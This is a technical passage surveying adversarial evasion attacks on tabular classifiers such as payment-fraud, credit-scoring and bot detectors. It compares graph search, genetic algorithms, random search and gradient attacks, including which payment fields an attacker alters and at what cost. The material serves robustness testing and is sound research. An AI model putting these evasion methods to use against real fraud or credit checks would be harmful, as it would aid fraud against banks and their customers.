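Uniform-cost search examines records in order of total cost. In the card example, it examines the original record, then the changes costing $0.10, $0.20 and $0.30, and then the new card at $20. Because it has already ruled out everything cheaper, the first record it finds that passes the detector has the lowest possible cost. This guarantee requires that no edge has a negative cost and that the queue never discards a candidate. If the search examines everything within the budget and finds no evading record, the graph contains none within that budget.

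The proof can take a long time. If all changes have equal weight and a solution needs at least three, uniform-cost search on the record with 180 options first expands all 15,571 records with at most two changes.

A* can prove the same result with less work if its estimate $h$ is "admissible", which means that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. The search must also reopen a closed record when it finds a cheaper route to it, as the version of Kulynych and colleagues does. They get an admissible estimate from the distance to the decision boundary when fractional values are allowed. Allowing more records can only make evasion cheaper, so this distance is never too high. For a linear detector with weights $w_i$, and costs equal to the sum of the changes in the encoded entries, the estimate is

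$$h(x)=\frac{z(x)}{\max_i|w_i|}$$

If the logit is 1.2 and the largest weight is 0.5, the entries must change by at least 2.4 in total. A category swap changes two entries by 1 each, so one swap is not enough.

They tested this on a logistic regression that detects Twitter bots, attacking the 41 accounts in the test set that it classified as bots. The minimum-cost evasion took 2.2 changes on average. A* expanded up to 32 times fewer records than uniform-cost search, but its extra calculations sometimes made it slower. Measuring robustness only by the distance to the decision boundary, with fractional values allowed, gave results up to 26 times lower than the true minimum cost. Ignoring the validity rules therefore made the detector look much easier to evade than it was.

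Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by $\varepsilon$, which makes the search greedier but guarantees a solution whose cost is at most $\varepsilon$ times the minimum. With $\varepsilon=5$, the running time fell by three orders of magnitude, and when the goal was only to change the decision, every solution still had the minimum cost.

Neural networks have no admissible estimate that is equally quick to compute. Formal verification can provide one for some networks, but it takes far more computation. Using the gradient in place of the weights can give an estimate that exceeds the true cost. Take $z=1-4\max(0,C-0.5)-0.1D$, where $C$ and $D$ are 0 or 1, start at 0 and cost 1 each to change. At the start the largest derivative is 0.1 in size, so the estimated cost is 10, but changing $C$ alone lowers $z$ to $-1$ at a cost of 1.

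Kulynych and colleagues tried the gradient estimate on a non-linear support vector machine. All the solutions had the minimum cost, although the method doesn't guarantee this. Unless $\varepsilon$ was above 2, computing the gradients used up the time saved. The A* variant that Kireev and colleagues tested uses the fraud probability as its estimate, which isn't admissible either. If the probability is 0.9 and a change costing 10 cents would be enough to evade the detector, the estimate is too high unless the search gives it a small weight.

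### When greedy search is provably close to the best

The 63% guarantee for greedy search depends on diminishing returns, or "submodularity". Let $F(S)$ be the largest fall in the logit that the attacker can achieve by changing only features in the set $S$. $F$ is submodular if, whenever $S$ is part of a larger set $T$ and $i$ is in neither,

$$F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\;\ge\;F(T\cup\{i\})-F(T)$$

In the $u$, $v$, $w$ example, adding $v$ to the empty set gains nothing, because the attacker would leave $v$ unchanged, but adding it to a set that contains $u$ gains 2. This violates the condition, and greedy search lowers the logit by only 0.2 out of a possible 2, or 10%.

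Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of text classifier under narrow conditions. The first is a simplified convolutional network whose windows don't overlap and whose output weights are never negative, and the proof covers only replacements that raise every filter's response. The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function, which excludes ReLU, $\max(0,h)$. The recurrent network in their experiments had 512 hidden units, so the proof doesn't cover it.

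Changes to the inputs of the fraud detector with one hidden layer would have diminishing returns if each feature had one alternative value, every output weight were positive and every permitted change lowered every hidden sum. Once a change has switched a neuron off, later changes can't lower its output further. But a trained detector normally has output weights of both signs, so a tester shouldn't rely on the 63% figure without checking for interactions.

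### Why no fast method works in every case

If the detector is linear and every change costs the same, the attacker can find the best value for each feature and make the changes with the largest effects. If costs differ, the attacker must choose the set of changes that has the largest total effect within a fixed budget, which is a knapsack problem. Bao and colleagues describe attacks on categorical data in general as an NP-hard knapsack problem, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

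Lei and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up exactly to a target. Even a network with two hidden neurons can encode this problem. Let four features, all initially 0, add 3, 7, 12 and 20 to a total $T$ when switched to 1, and let

$$z=\max(0,T-22)+\max(0,22-T)-0.5$$

The logit is negative only if $T$ is exactly 22, which requires choosing 3, 7 and 12. Greedy search first takes 20 and then 3, which brings the total to 23 and the logit to 0.5. No single change lowers the logit further, so the search fails. With four features there are only 16 combinations to test, but with 50 there are about 10¹⁵. An attack that always found the solution quickly would also solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

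This result applies to the worst case. If an attacker can change only three features, each with a few possible values, a tester can check every combination.

### What a grid can miss

Each record in the graph must have a finite number of neighbours, so Kireev and colleagues restrict numeric features to a grid of values. A coarse grid speeds up the search but can miss cheaper solutions. If a detector flags a payment of 200 dollars but passes payments of 143 dollars or less, the attacker needs to cut the payment by 57 dollars. On a grid with 50-dollar steps, the attacker has to cut it by 100 dollars, because a payment of 150 dollars is still flagged. If the detector passes only amounts between 110 and 120 dollars, the same grid contains no solution.

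Uniform-cost search doesn't solve this, because its proof covers only the records in the graph. It would report a minimum cut of 100 dollars in the first case and no evading payment in the second. A finer grid reduces the error but quickly increases the work. With 10 numeric features, there are 3,645 ways to change two of them if each has 10 grid values, and 441,045 if each has 100.

Searching a grid of values misses nothing if the detector uses the same grid. In the Twitter experiment of Kulynych and colleagues, the detector sorted almost every numeric feature into 20 buckets, so changing a value within its bucket didn't change the score. For a network that takes exact amounts as input, a tester can search a coarse grid first and then a finer one around the best records. Projected gradient steps on the numeric fields can also refine these records, because they don't restrict amounts to a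 grid.

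## Evolutionary and random search

Graph searches test changes in a systematic order and usually restrict numeric features to a grid. Evolutionary and random searches try random changes, so an amount can take any value in its range, and they use the detector's scores to select which changes to keep. MOEVA, an evolutionary attack designed for tabular data, works on a population of altered records at once, while Square Attack, a random search from image research, works on a single record.

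### Testing a bank's overdraft system

MOEVA grew out of *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), in which Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked a working credit-scoring system. When a payment would overdraw an account at the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg, the system either approves it or advises an employee to reject it. Unlike a neural fraud detector, the system is a random forest of 500 decision trees and predicts whether the customer will repay in time. Each request has 46 features, and the attacker could change 16 of them.

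Existing attacks never succeeded, because every request they altered broke at least one validity rule. If those rules are ignored, an attack designed for decision trees changed the decision on 74.86% of the requests. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, run on a neural network trained to imitate the forest, changed it on 80%, and a projected gradient attack changed it on 17.3%.

Ghamizi and colleagues therefore built their own attack, CoEvA2, which is a genetic algorithm. For each rejected request, it works as follows:

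1. Create 40 versions of the request, with random values for the 16 changeable features. These values respect each feature's range and categories, but not the relations between features.
2. Give each version a fitness score, where lower is better.
3. Compare the versions in pairs and discard the worse of each pair.
4. Create children from the survivors by crossover, which combines the features of two parents.
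5. Mutate the children by changing each feature at random with a probability of 1/16, or one feature per child on average.
6. Return to step 2 with the survivors and their children, and stop after 10,000 generations.

The fitness score is a weighted sum of four objectives:

$$2\,p(x)+d(x,x_0)+\frac{100}{a(x)}+1000\,v(x)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct decision (rejection), $d$ is the distance from the original request $x_0$, $a$ is the rescaled overdraft amount and $v$ is the average violation of the rules. Ghamizi and colleagues ran the attack, and versions without some of the objectives, on 4,000 requests that the bank's system had correctly rejected. The table shows the share of requests for which each version found a suitable record.

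| Objectives | Valid | Approved | Valid and approved | Also over 1,000 currency units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| No distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| No overdraft amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Validity only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the search surprisingly found no valid records, even though validity was its only objective. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that it moved too far from the original request, which is always valid. Keeping the distance small apparently helped the search find valid records.

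The weights strongly affect which records survive. An average violation of 0.002 adds 2 to the fitness score, as much as raising the probability of rejection from 0 to 1. Other things being equal, a slightly invalid record therefore ranks below a valid one even if the system is certain to approve the first and reject the second. The weights came from the bank's requirements and experience, so a tester with different data would have to choose them again.

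### MOEVA: three separate objectives

Simonetto and colleagues removed these weights in MOEVA, which they introduced in the 2021 paper alongside CPGD. MOEVA minimizes three objectives separately:

- the probability that the detector assigns to the correct class
- the distance from the original record
- the total penalty for broken validity rules, calculated as in CPGD

The population starts as copies of the original record, so the search begins with valid records instead of random ones. Crossover and mutation then produce new records, and an algorithm called R-NSGA-III selects which ones to keep.

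R-NSGA-III compares records by "dominance". One record dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Take the lender that offers only 36- or 60-month terms, where a 36-month loan has a logit of 2 and each extra month lowers it by 0.1. Measuring both distance and violation in months gives:

| Term in months | Fraud probability | Distance | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
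| 30 | 0.93 | 6 | 6 |
| 36 (original) | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.75 | 9 | 9 |
| 52 | 0.60 | 16 | 8 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 24 | 0 |

The original dominates the 30-month record, which is worse on all three objectives. None of the remaining records dominates another, because each longer term has a lower fraud probability but a greater distance. These non-dominated records form the first "front". The second front contains the records dominated only by members of the first, and so on.

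R-NSGA-III fills the next generation one front at a time. If a front has more records than places left, the algorithm chooses among them using reference points, which represent preferred trade-offs between the objectives. This keeps the survivors from all clustering around one trade-off.

A gradient attack with a penalty of 1 per month would return from 45 months to 36. MOEVA can keep the 45-month record because its fraud probability is lower than the original's. A mutation might then produce the 52-month record, and another might produce the valid 60-month record. The search can continue from the original at the same time, so it loses little if the invalid records don't lead to a valid one.

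Using separate objectives doesn't guarantee that the search keeps every record that could be useful later. In the earlier example with features $u$, $v$ and $w$, changing only $u$ raises the logit and the distance without making the record any more valid. The original record therefore dominates the changed one, which survives only if the better fronts leave room in the population.

Mutation can also get the search unstuck, because it can change $u$ and $v$ in the same child. With CoEvA2's mutation rate of 1/16, two particular features both mutate in about one child in 256, or about once every 13 generations at 20 children per generation. Three particular features mutate together only about once every 205 generations. The search may need several such mutations if each feature has many possible values.

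In their survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for this general approach because a population of non-dominated solutions can represent many trade-offs without a single predefined weighting. It is less clear that this makes an attack stronger. Ghamizi and colleagues also tried tuning their weights automatically and replacing the weighted sum with NSGA-II, a related multi-objective algorithm. Both brought only limited improvements over the weights they had chosen with the bank. The clearer benefit is that the tester doesn't have to choose weights for every new dataset.

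### Why scores are enough

MOEVA gets the first objective from the detector's output and calculates the other two from the record. Selection only compares these values, so the attack never needs a derivative. Ghamizi and colleagues could therefore attack a random forest directly with the same kind of search.

The rules don't need to be differentiable either. In TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022), Maxime Cordy, a co-author of both papers, explains that a genetic algorithm can include the rules directly, while a gradient attack has to build them into a differentiable loss. The search still works better when the penalty measures how badly a record breaks a rule. A penalty of 1 for every invalid record and 0 for every valid one doesn't show whether a change brought an invalid record closer to validity.

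Equality rules are also hard to satisfy with random changes. A mutation that raises a loan from 10,000 to 11,000 dollars is very unlikely to set the instalment to exactly 365.36 dollars as well. A tester can allow a small tolerance or add a repair step.

If the attacker sees only decisions, the first objective has just two values, and MOEVA loses most of its guidance.

### The first comparison with a gradient attack

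Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA and CPGD against the same neural networks, one trained on LCLD loan data and one on CTU-13 botnet traffic. An attack succeeded on a record only if the network misclassified the altered record and that record obeyed the validity rules. CPGD had access to the full gradient, while MOEVA used only the predicted probabilities.

| Data | CPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 9.85% | 97.48% |
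| CTU-13 | 0% | 100% |

MOEVA was much stronger while using less information about the network, but it needed many generations. On CTU-13, it succeeded on 12.92% of the records after 100 generations and on 100% after 1,000.

The loan result exaggerates the advantage of search because CPGD was a weak gradient attack. Simonetto and colleagues later improved it greatly with CAPGD. The botnet result has held up better, since CAPGD also failed on that data.

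### Square Attack: one record and random proposals

Random search can be much simpler than a genetic algorithm. The attack makes a random change to a record, sends the result to the detector and keeps the change only if the loss improves. If the record has a fraud probability of 0.90, the attack discards a change that raises it to 0.93 but keeps one that lowers it to 0.85 and continues from there.

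*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) applies random search to images. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), each proposal changes a small square of neighbouring pixels, and the squares shrink on a fixed schedule. The attack always uses the full perturbation budget, so under an $L_\infty$ limit it moves the colour values in the square to their upper or lower limits. The squares suit convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches.

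On ImageNet photographs, Square Attack needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best previous $L_\infty$ attack of its kind. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it can even outperform gradient attacks that have full access to the network. Gradient masking doesn't affect it, so it can serve as the gradient-free check when a gradient attack fails.

### What a square becomes in a table

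A table row has no equivalent of neighbouring pixels, because the order of its columns is arbitrary. If an implementation treats the row as an image one pixel high, a square becomes a run of adjacent columns. Income and loan term might then change together only because they are stored side by side. A tester can check whether the attack depends on column order by shuffling the columns and retraining the detector, or by shuffling only the order in which the attack picks them. The attack does depend on it if its success rate changes by more than chance would explain.

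The closest equivalent is a random group of features that shrinks over time. The attack might begin by moving six numeric features to their limits at once, and later move one at a time. For a categorical feature, it should replace the whole category.

Changing several features at once can help the attack avoid local optima. In the example with $u$, $v$ and $w$, a proposal that changes two features at random picks $u$ and $v$ one time in three. The logit then falls from 1 to −1, and the attack succeeds. Once each proposal changes only one feature, the attack can get stuck in the same local optima as greedy search.

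An attack that always uses the full budget is more likely to fail on a payment than on an image. The earlier detector flags a payment of 200 dollars but passes amounts between 110 and 120 dollars. If the budget allows a change of 100 dollars either way, the attack tries 100 and 300 dollars, and both fail. Drawing amounts from the whole permitted range would solve this problem, but the attack would no longer make the large changes that help it work quickly on images.

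The acceptance rule also has to account for validity. If it considers only the loss, the attack can end on an impossible record. If it rejects every invalid proposal, the attack has to switch from 36 months to 60 in one step. Repairing each proposal before scoring it avoids both problems when the validity rules are formulas, such as the one for the instalment.

### Does the choice of optimiser matter?

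*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compares seven general-purpose optimisers as attacks on image classifiers. The attacks could change every colour value in an image, 3,072 for each CIFAR-10 picture and 150,528 for each ImageNet picture. The data contain no fraud records, categorical fields or relations between fields.

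The first experiment tested whether a simple local search would be enough. The search raises randomly chosen colour values, keeping each change that doesn't make the objective worse, until the classifier mislabels the image. It then reduces each change as far as it can while the image is still mislabelled. Repeated runs on the same image ended with different perturbations of varying quality, so the problem has many local optima. A single run of a single-path search may give a poor result by chance.

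The seven optimisers then each had a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations, with the default settings of a software library. They maximized

$$-\ln p(x+\delta)-\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\alpha$ is the weight on keeping the change small. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 when each colour value could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. DE stands for differential evolution, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. JADE, SADE and SHADE are versions of DE that adjust their own settings.

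| Optimiser | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=10$ | $\alpha=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57.1% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 75.3% | 63.6% |
| SHADE | 55.8% | 89.6% | 76.6% | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| JADE | 54.5% | 81.8% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| DE | 59.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| SADE | 55.8% | 66.2% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Grey Wolf Optimizer | 10.4% | 62.3% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
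| INFO | 53.2% | 53.2% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 51.9% |

Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the genetic algorithm and SHADE did best overall because they combined high success rates with small changes. But the ranking depends on $\alpha$. The Grey Wolf Optimizer, which moves candidates towards the best ones found so far, came last without a distance penalty and first with the two largest penalties. Changing $\alpha$ moved the genetic algorithm's success rate by 40 percentage points, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst optimisers at $\alpha=0.1$.

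The size of the allowed change mattered even more. When colour values could change by only 0.01, no optimiser succeeded on more than about 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, and none succeeded on any ImageNet images.

Small differences in the table mean little because the samples appear to be small. The CIFAR-10 success rates are all multiples of 1/77, which suggests 77 images, so one image accounts for 1.3 percentage points. The ImageNet rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 images. With $\alpha=0$, every success on CIFAR-10 came at the first recorded step, so the successes probably came from the random starting population rather than the evolution that followed. It is unclear why later iterations added none.

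The study didn't include a gradient attack, so it can't show whether search is stronger. For fraud detectors, it mainly suggests that testers should try several settings before judging an optimiser. Its ranking may not hold for records with a few dozen features and strict validity rules.

### Queries, settings and failed searches

Evolutionary attacks can use a large number of queries. With 40 records per generation and 10,000 generations, CoEvA2 can evaluate up to 400,000 records for each starting request. The bank's system had processed only slightly more overdraft requests than that in 30 months. Such a search is practical for a bank testing its own copy of a model, but an outsider could hardly submit that many requests unnoticed. Even with direct access and about six processor cores, the 4,000 runs took around 24 days, or almost nine minutes per request.

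Much of that time may have been unnecessary. In the successful runs, the records became valid after about 100 generations and reached the maximum overdraft within 200. But MOEVA's result on CTU-13 after 100 generations shows that stopping the search early can be badly misleading on other data. Dong and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by using a faster surrogate to estimate the results of slow evaluations, or by improving individual candidates with local information such as gradients.

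An evolutionary attack also has more settings than a simple greedy search. The tester must choose the population size, the number of generations, the crossover and mutation rules, and either weights or reference points. Ghamizi and colleagues found that a larger population made no difference and that other settings changes had minor effects. But the number of generations on CTU-13 and the distance weight in the image tests had large effects. A tester can increase the number of generations until the success rate stops rising, although a long plateau doesn't prove that the search has found everything.

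A failed search doesn't show whether a successful record exists. CoEvA2 failed on 91.55% of the requests. The 30 fixed features may have made evasion impossible in some cases, and the search may have missed a solution in others, but the results don't show which failures were which.

The same problem affects tests of a defence. Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the bank's model on 4,000 successful altered requests, then ran CoEvA2 against it from 4,000 new starting points. Every run failed, and they concluded that the system had become immune to their attack. This suggests, with 95% confidence, that the same attack would succeed on fewer than about 0.075% of similar requests. A different attack, or the same one with other settings, could still succeed.

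An exact method could settle the question in principle, but may take too long. Ghamizi and colleagues tried an attack that converts a random forest into logical formulas and gives them to a solver. They tested it on a home-equity loan dataset that had half as many features as the bank's and whose rules were simple, involving at most two features each. After 20 hours, the solver hadn't found any valid record that evaded the model.

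## Comparisons on payment-fraud data

Much of the evidence so far comes from loans, network traffic and images. Two studies each compared a gradient attack with a search attack on the same neural payment-fraud detectors. In the experiment by Kireev and colleagues, the search attack was clearly stronger. In FraudBench, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, the gradient attack did somewhat more damage on two of four datasets, and there was no meaningful difference on the other two. Both studies used the IEEE-CIS payment data, but their attackers changed different kinds of fields.

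### Three fields with prices

In Kireev and colleagues' study, the attacker can change only a payment's device type (for $0.10), email domain ($0.20) and card type ($20). The detectors rely on these fields to some extent. Blanking them out in both training and testing lowered average accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. Random guessing scored 50%, which suggests the test data contained about as many frauds as genuine payments. On the raw data, a detector that approved every payment would be right 96.5% of the time.

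The attacker has a budget of $10, $30 or the amount of the payment, which represents a fraudster willing to break even. In a talk on the paper, Kireev and colleagues give the example of three changes that cost $34.50 in total, which would be worth making for a $267 payment but not for a $28 one. In the IEEE-CIS test, all three changes cost $20.30, so the break-even budget limits the attacker only on payments below that amount.

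The table gives the success rate of Universal Greedy, the paper's search attack, at each of three beam widths. Each figure is an average over TabNet, a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees.

| Budget | Width 1 | Width 10 | Width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45.32% | 45.32% | 45.32% |
| $30 | 56.57% | 56.01% | 56.53% |
| Payment amount | 56.22% | 55.65% | 56.18% |
| No limit | 68.20% | 56.01% | 56.53% |

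Within each of the three budgets, varying the beam width changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. Changing the scoring rule also had little effect. At $10, A* succeeded on 42.37% of the payments, three percentage points lower than Universal Greedy. About four-fifths of the successes at $30 were also possible at $10, so they didn't need a new card.

In the last row, removing the budget limit raises the success rate for a beam width of 1 by almost 12 points. This is odd, because a $30 budget already covers every combination, and removing the limit changes nothing for widths of 10 and 100. Kireev and colleagues don't explain the increase, and it would be unwise to conclude from it that a narrow beam works better than a wide one.

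TabNet was much more vulnerable than these averages suggest. Search could make close to 100% of the test payments evade TabNet, while search's success rate against the logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower.

### The gradient attack that lost

Kireev and colleagues compared Universal Greedy, a search attack, with a projected gradient attack only on TabNet, because the gradient attack needs a differentiable detector or a substitute for one. They ran the gradient attack with 100 steps and with 1,000. Universal Greedy succeeded more often than either version at all three budgets, and its successful records cost less on average. They present these results in a chart without exact figures. Universal Greedy also needed less information than the gradient attack, since it used only the detector's fraud probability.

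In their talk, Kireev and colleagues conclude that the standard gradient attack "fails within our threat models". They are more careful in the paper, where they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully like for like because earlier attacks on tabular data don't use dollar costs. They had to build their own gradient attack, loosely based on LowProFool, which turned out to be a weak baseline on loan data. Their result therefore applies to one adaptation of the method.

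The details of this adaptation probably explain part of the defeat. The attack lets categories take fractional values and charges for them in proportion:

$$\bar c_i=\text{price}_i\times\tfrac12\sum_k|x'_{ik}-x_{ik}|$$

Here $i$ is a categorical feature, $k$ runs over its one-hot entries, and $\text{price}_i$ is the price of the cheapest switch. A complete switch changes two entries by 1 each and costs the full price. A change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) costs half as much.

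With a $10 budget, the attack can therefore buy half of a new $20 card, even though cards can't be split. When the attack converts its result back into real categories, it either returns to the old card or exceeds the budget, and the money spent on the half card is wasted. Universal Greedy avoids this problem because it only evaluates complete changes.

Cheap features have the opposite problem, because the attack can move them too far. Each step changes the entries by a total of $2\varepsilon/n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget in dollars and $n$ is the number of steps. With a $10 budget, the steps add up to 20, although switching all three features takes only 6. The published algorithm doesn't keep the entries between 0 and 1, so the device block could move from (1, 0) to (−4, 5) for 50 cents. The attack would then compute its gradient at a record that resembles no real payment. Running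 1,000 steps instead of 100 doesn't help, because each step is a tenth as long and the total distance is the same.

The attack also starts only from the original record. Random restarts, a better projection or a final test of several real categories might have narrowed the gap. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues more broadly that existing optimization procedures cannot handle categorical features directly.

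Categorical features can't be the whole explanation, though. Kireev and colleagues found equivalent results when they ran the same comparison on Twitter-bot data, which has numeric features. The cause there may be the step size or feature scaling, but they didn't test either.

### How much was left for search to find

Universal Greedy also found evasions that cost close to the minimum. Kireev and colleagues compared it on the same payments with uniform-cost search, which is guaranteed to find the cheapest evasion. On TabNet, Universal Greedy's evasions cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all three detectors, the average was 1.80 times the minimum and the median was exactly 1, with some outliers above 100 times.

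With these prices, a ratio above 100 is possible only if the attack bought a new card when a new device or email domain alone would have been enough. Greedy search can do this if it changes the device first and the email domain that would have worked alone no longer works with the new device. Such cases may be rare. If 0.8% of the records cost 101 times the minimum and the rest were optimal, the average ratio would be 1.80.

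These results are only weak evidence of how greedy search performs on harder problems. Kireev and colleagues don't give the number of possible combinations, but it must be small. With, say, 3 device types, 60 email domains and 4 card types, there would be 720 combinations, and only 180 of them would keep the original card and fit the $10 budget. A neural network can score 720 records in a single batch, probably in less time than the 1 to 10 seconds per record that Kireev and colleagues report for their graph search. A tester with a problem of this size could therefore check every combination without using a gradient or a clever search.

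The comparison with the gradient attack covers only the payment and Twitter-bot datasets. The home-loan dataset would have been a harder test, because the attacker can change 28 features there.

### A weak attack that still helps in training

Adversarial training means training a detector on altered records so that it learns to classify them correctly. Graph search was too slow for this, so Kireev and colleagues used a fast 20-step gradient attack that allowed fractional categories. They then tested the trained detectors with Universal Greedy.

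The training worked on IEEE-CIS, where search achieved substantial success and profit only when the attacker spent more than the budget used in training. An attack that is too weak to test robustness reliably can therefore still produce useful training examples. However, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the three changeable fields would have been better.

This design also makes the test more trustworthy, because the search attack doesn't fail in all the same cases as the gradient attack. A detector that resisted the gradient attack only because its gradients were misleading would probably have failed the test.

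### Four ways to apply the rules

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to measure how much the treatment of validity rules affects the result. Their neural detector is a network with two hidden layers. The gradient attack is CAPGD with ten steps and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1, and they ran it in four versions:

1. **No rules.** The attack changes any feature within the limit, and every altered record counts.
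2. **Filtering.** The attack is the same, but a checker discards invalid records afterwards.
3. **Repair.** The attack corrects the record after every step. On LCLD it recalculates the instalment, and on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov it turns each one-hot block back into a single category.
4. **Repair and mask.** The attack also leaves alone every field that a real attacker couldn't change, such as a credit bureau's records.

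With the mask, one step is

$$x^{(k+1)}=R\Big(P\big(x^{(k)}+m\odot\Delta^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

where $\Delta^{(k)}$ is the proposed change and $m$ contains a 1 for each changeable feature and a 0 for each fixed one. $P$ enforces the distance limit and $R$ is the repair. Without the mask, every entry of $m$ is 1.

The next table shows the results for the undefended neural detector, averaged over three random seeds. Each cell gives the number of feasible flips, followed by the PR-AUC.

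| Data | No rules | Filtering | Repair | Repair and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 3.7; 0.105 | 3.7; 0.306 | 2,071.0; 0.105 | 2,832.3; 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0; 0.075 | 0; 0.433 | 93.7; 0.079 | 4.3; 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0; 0.005 | 0; 0.626 | 17.0; 0.440 | 13.0; 0.501 |

CCFD isn't in the table because its anonymised features allow no meaningful rules, so filtering changed nothing there.

### What filtering hides

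On IEEE-CIS, no altered payment passed the checker, so the PR-AUC after filtering does not measure robustness to the attacks. It is 0.433, the same as without any attack, and a tester who looked only at the filtering column would conclude that the detectors were almost perfectly robust. Zeng and colleagues say they removed the invalid records, but the identical score suggests that they replaced them with the original records.

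Zeng and colleagues interpret the filtered score as a measure of how many of an attack's records pass the check. That seems right, and it affects how to read their comparison of detectors under Square Attack. Without rules, the neural network did best on IEEE-CIS and the boosted trees did worst. Filtering reversed the order. The neural network's filtered score is nearly the same as its score without an attack, so the second ranking may largely reflect how well each detector finds ordinary fraud.

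On LCLD, repair produced 2,832.3 feasible flips, about 10.6% of the test set, compared with 0.014% after filtering. The test set contains about 26,800 loans, since it is a fifth of a 10% sample. Some of the flips may exceed the official distance limit, because the published algorithm repairs the instalment after it enforces the limit and doesn't check the distance again.

### Why the mask helped on loans and hurt on payments

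The mask raised the number of feasible flips on LCLD even though it takes options away from the attacker. Any record the attack can reach with the mask is also available without it, so the lower figure without the mask, 2,071.0, must reflect a weakness of the attack.

The total number of flips supports this. Without the mask, 73.2% of flips were valid, which implies a total of about 2,829, nearly the same as the 2,832.3 with the mask. The mask made the flips valid but did not increase their number. The repair on LCLD covers only the instalment formula, so an unmasked attack can still break other rules, such as the rule that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. With the mask, the attack presumably left most of the fields in those rules unchanged.

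On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect and reduced the feasible flips from 93.7 to 4.3. The PR-AUC under attack rose from 0.079 to 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the detector gets much of its information from fields the attacker can't influence. Their mask is conservative, so a less restrictive one might allow more flips.

On Sparkov, repairing the one-hot blocks alone raised the PR-AUC from 0.005 to 0.440, undoing 70% of the damage. Most of the attack's apparent success there came from records with fractional categories.

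A limit of 0.1 is too small to switch a category, so this repair always restores the original category. The repaired attacks on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov therefore changed only numeric features.

### CAPGD against Square Attack

Zeng and colleagues also ran Square Attack, the random-search attack from image research, on the same detector. They ran it without rules and with filtering, but not with repair. The two attacks can therefore be meaningfully compared only without rules, where both may produce impossible records. The table gives the PR-AUC and its standard deviation over the three runs. A lower PR-AUC means a stronger attack.

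| Data | No attack | CAPGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 ± 0.189 | 0.598 ± 0.262 | 0.651 ± 0.216 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 ± 0.033 | 0.075 ± 0.013 | 0.109 ± 0.024 |
| LCLD | 0.308 ± 0.003 | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.121 ± 0.003 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 ± 0.033 | 0.005 ± 0.000 | 0.003 ± 0.000 |

To judge these gaps, it helps to know how low the PR-AUC can go. The worst possible ranking places every fraud below every genuine record. If a share $\pi$ of the records is fraudulent, a threshold that catches a share $r$ of the frauds also flags every genuine record, and the precision is $\pi r/(1-\pi+\pi r)$. Averaging this over all values of $r$ gives the minimum:

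$$1+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\ln(1-\pi)$$

This is about 0.11 for LCLD, 0.018 for IEEE-CIS and 0.003 for Sparkov. A random ranking would score about 0.20, 0.035 and 0.006.

On LCLD, CAPGD reached the minimum, so no attack could have beaten it on this measure. Square Attack was slightly weaker, but the gap is large compared with the spread between runs. On Sparkov, both attacks left the detector no better than random, so Square Attack's lead of 0.002 makes no practical difference.

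IEEE-CIS is the only payment dataset in the table on which the gap between CAPGD and Square Attack might matter. CAPGD was ahead by 0.034, but the one-standard-deviation ranges around the two averages just overlap, and there were only three runs. Square Attack still achieved about 90% of CAPGD's reduction in PR-AUC on both IEEE-CIS and LCLD, without using the gradient.

The CCFD results can't show which attack is stronger. The test set contains only about ten frauds, so the rank of one fraud can change the PR-AUC considerably. The spread between runs is several times larger than the gap between the attacks. CAPGD didn't change any decisions on this data, and Square Attack apparently didn't either.

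The two attacks also flipped similar numbers of decisions. Square Attack changed 192.0 on IEEE-CIS and 2,797.3 on LCLD, while CAPGD with repair changed about 198 and 2,829. The CAPGD counts include invalid records. Zeng and colleagues don't define the Square Attack count, but it appears to include them too, because filtering out invalid records would probably not have brought the PR-AUC on LCLD back to 0.305 if all 2,797.3 flips had been valid. The comparison is rough because only CAPGD used repair in these runs.

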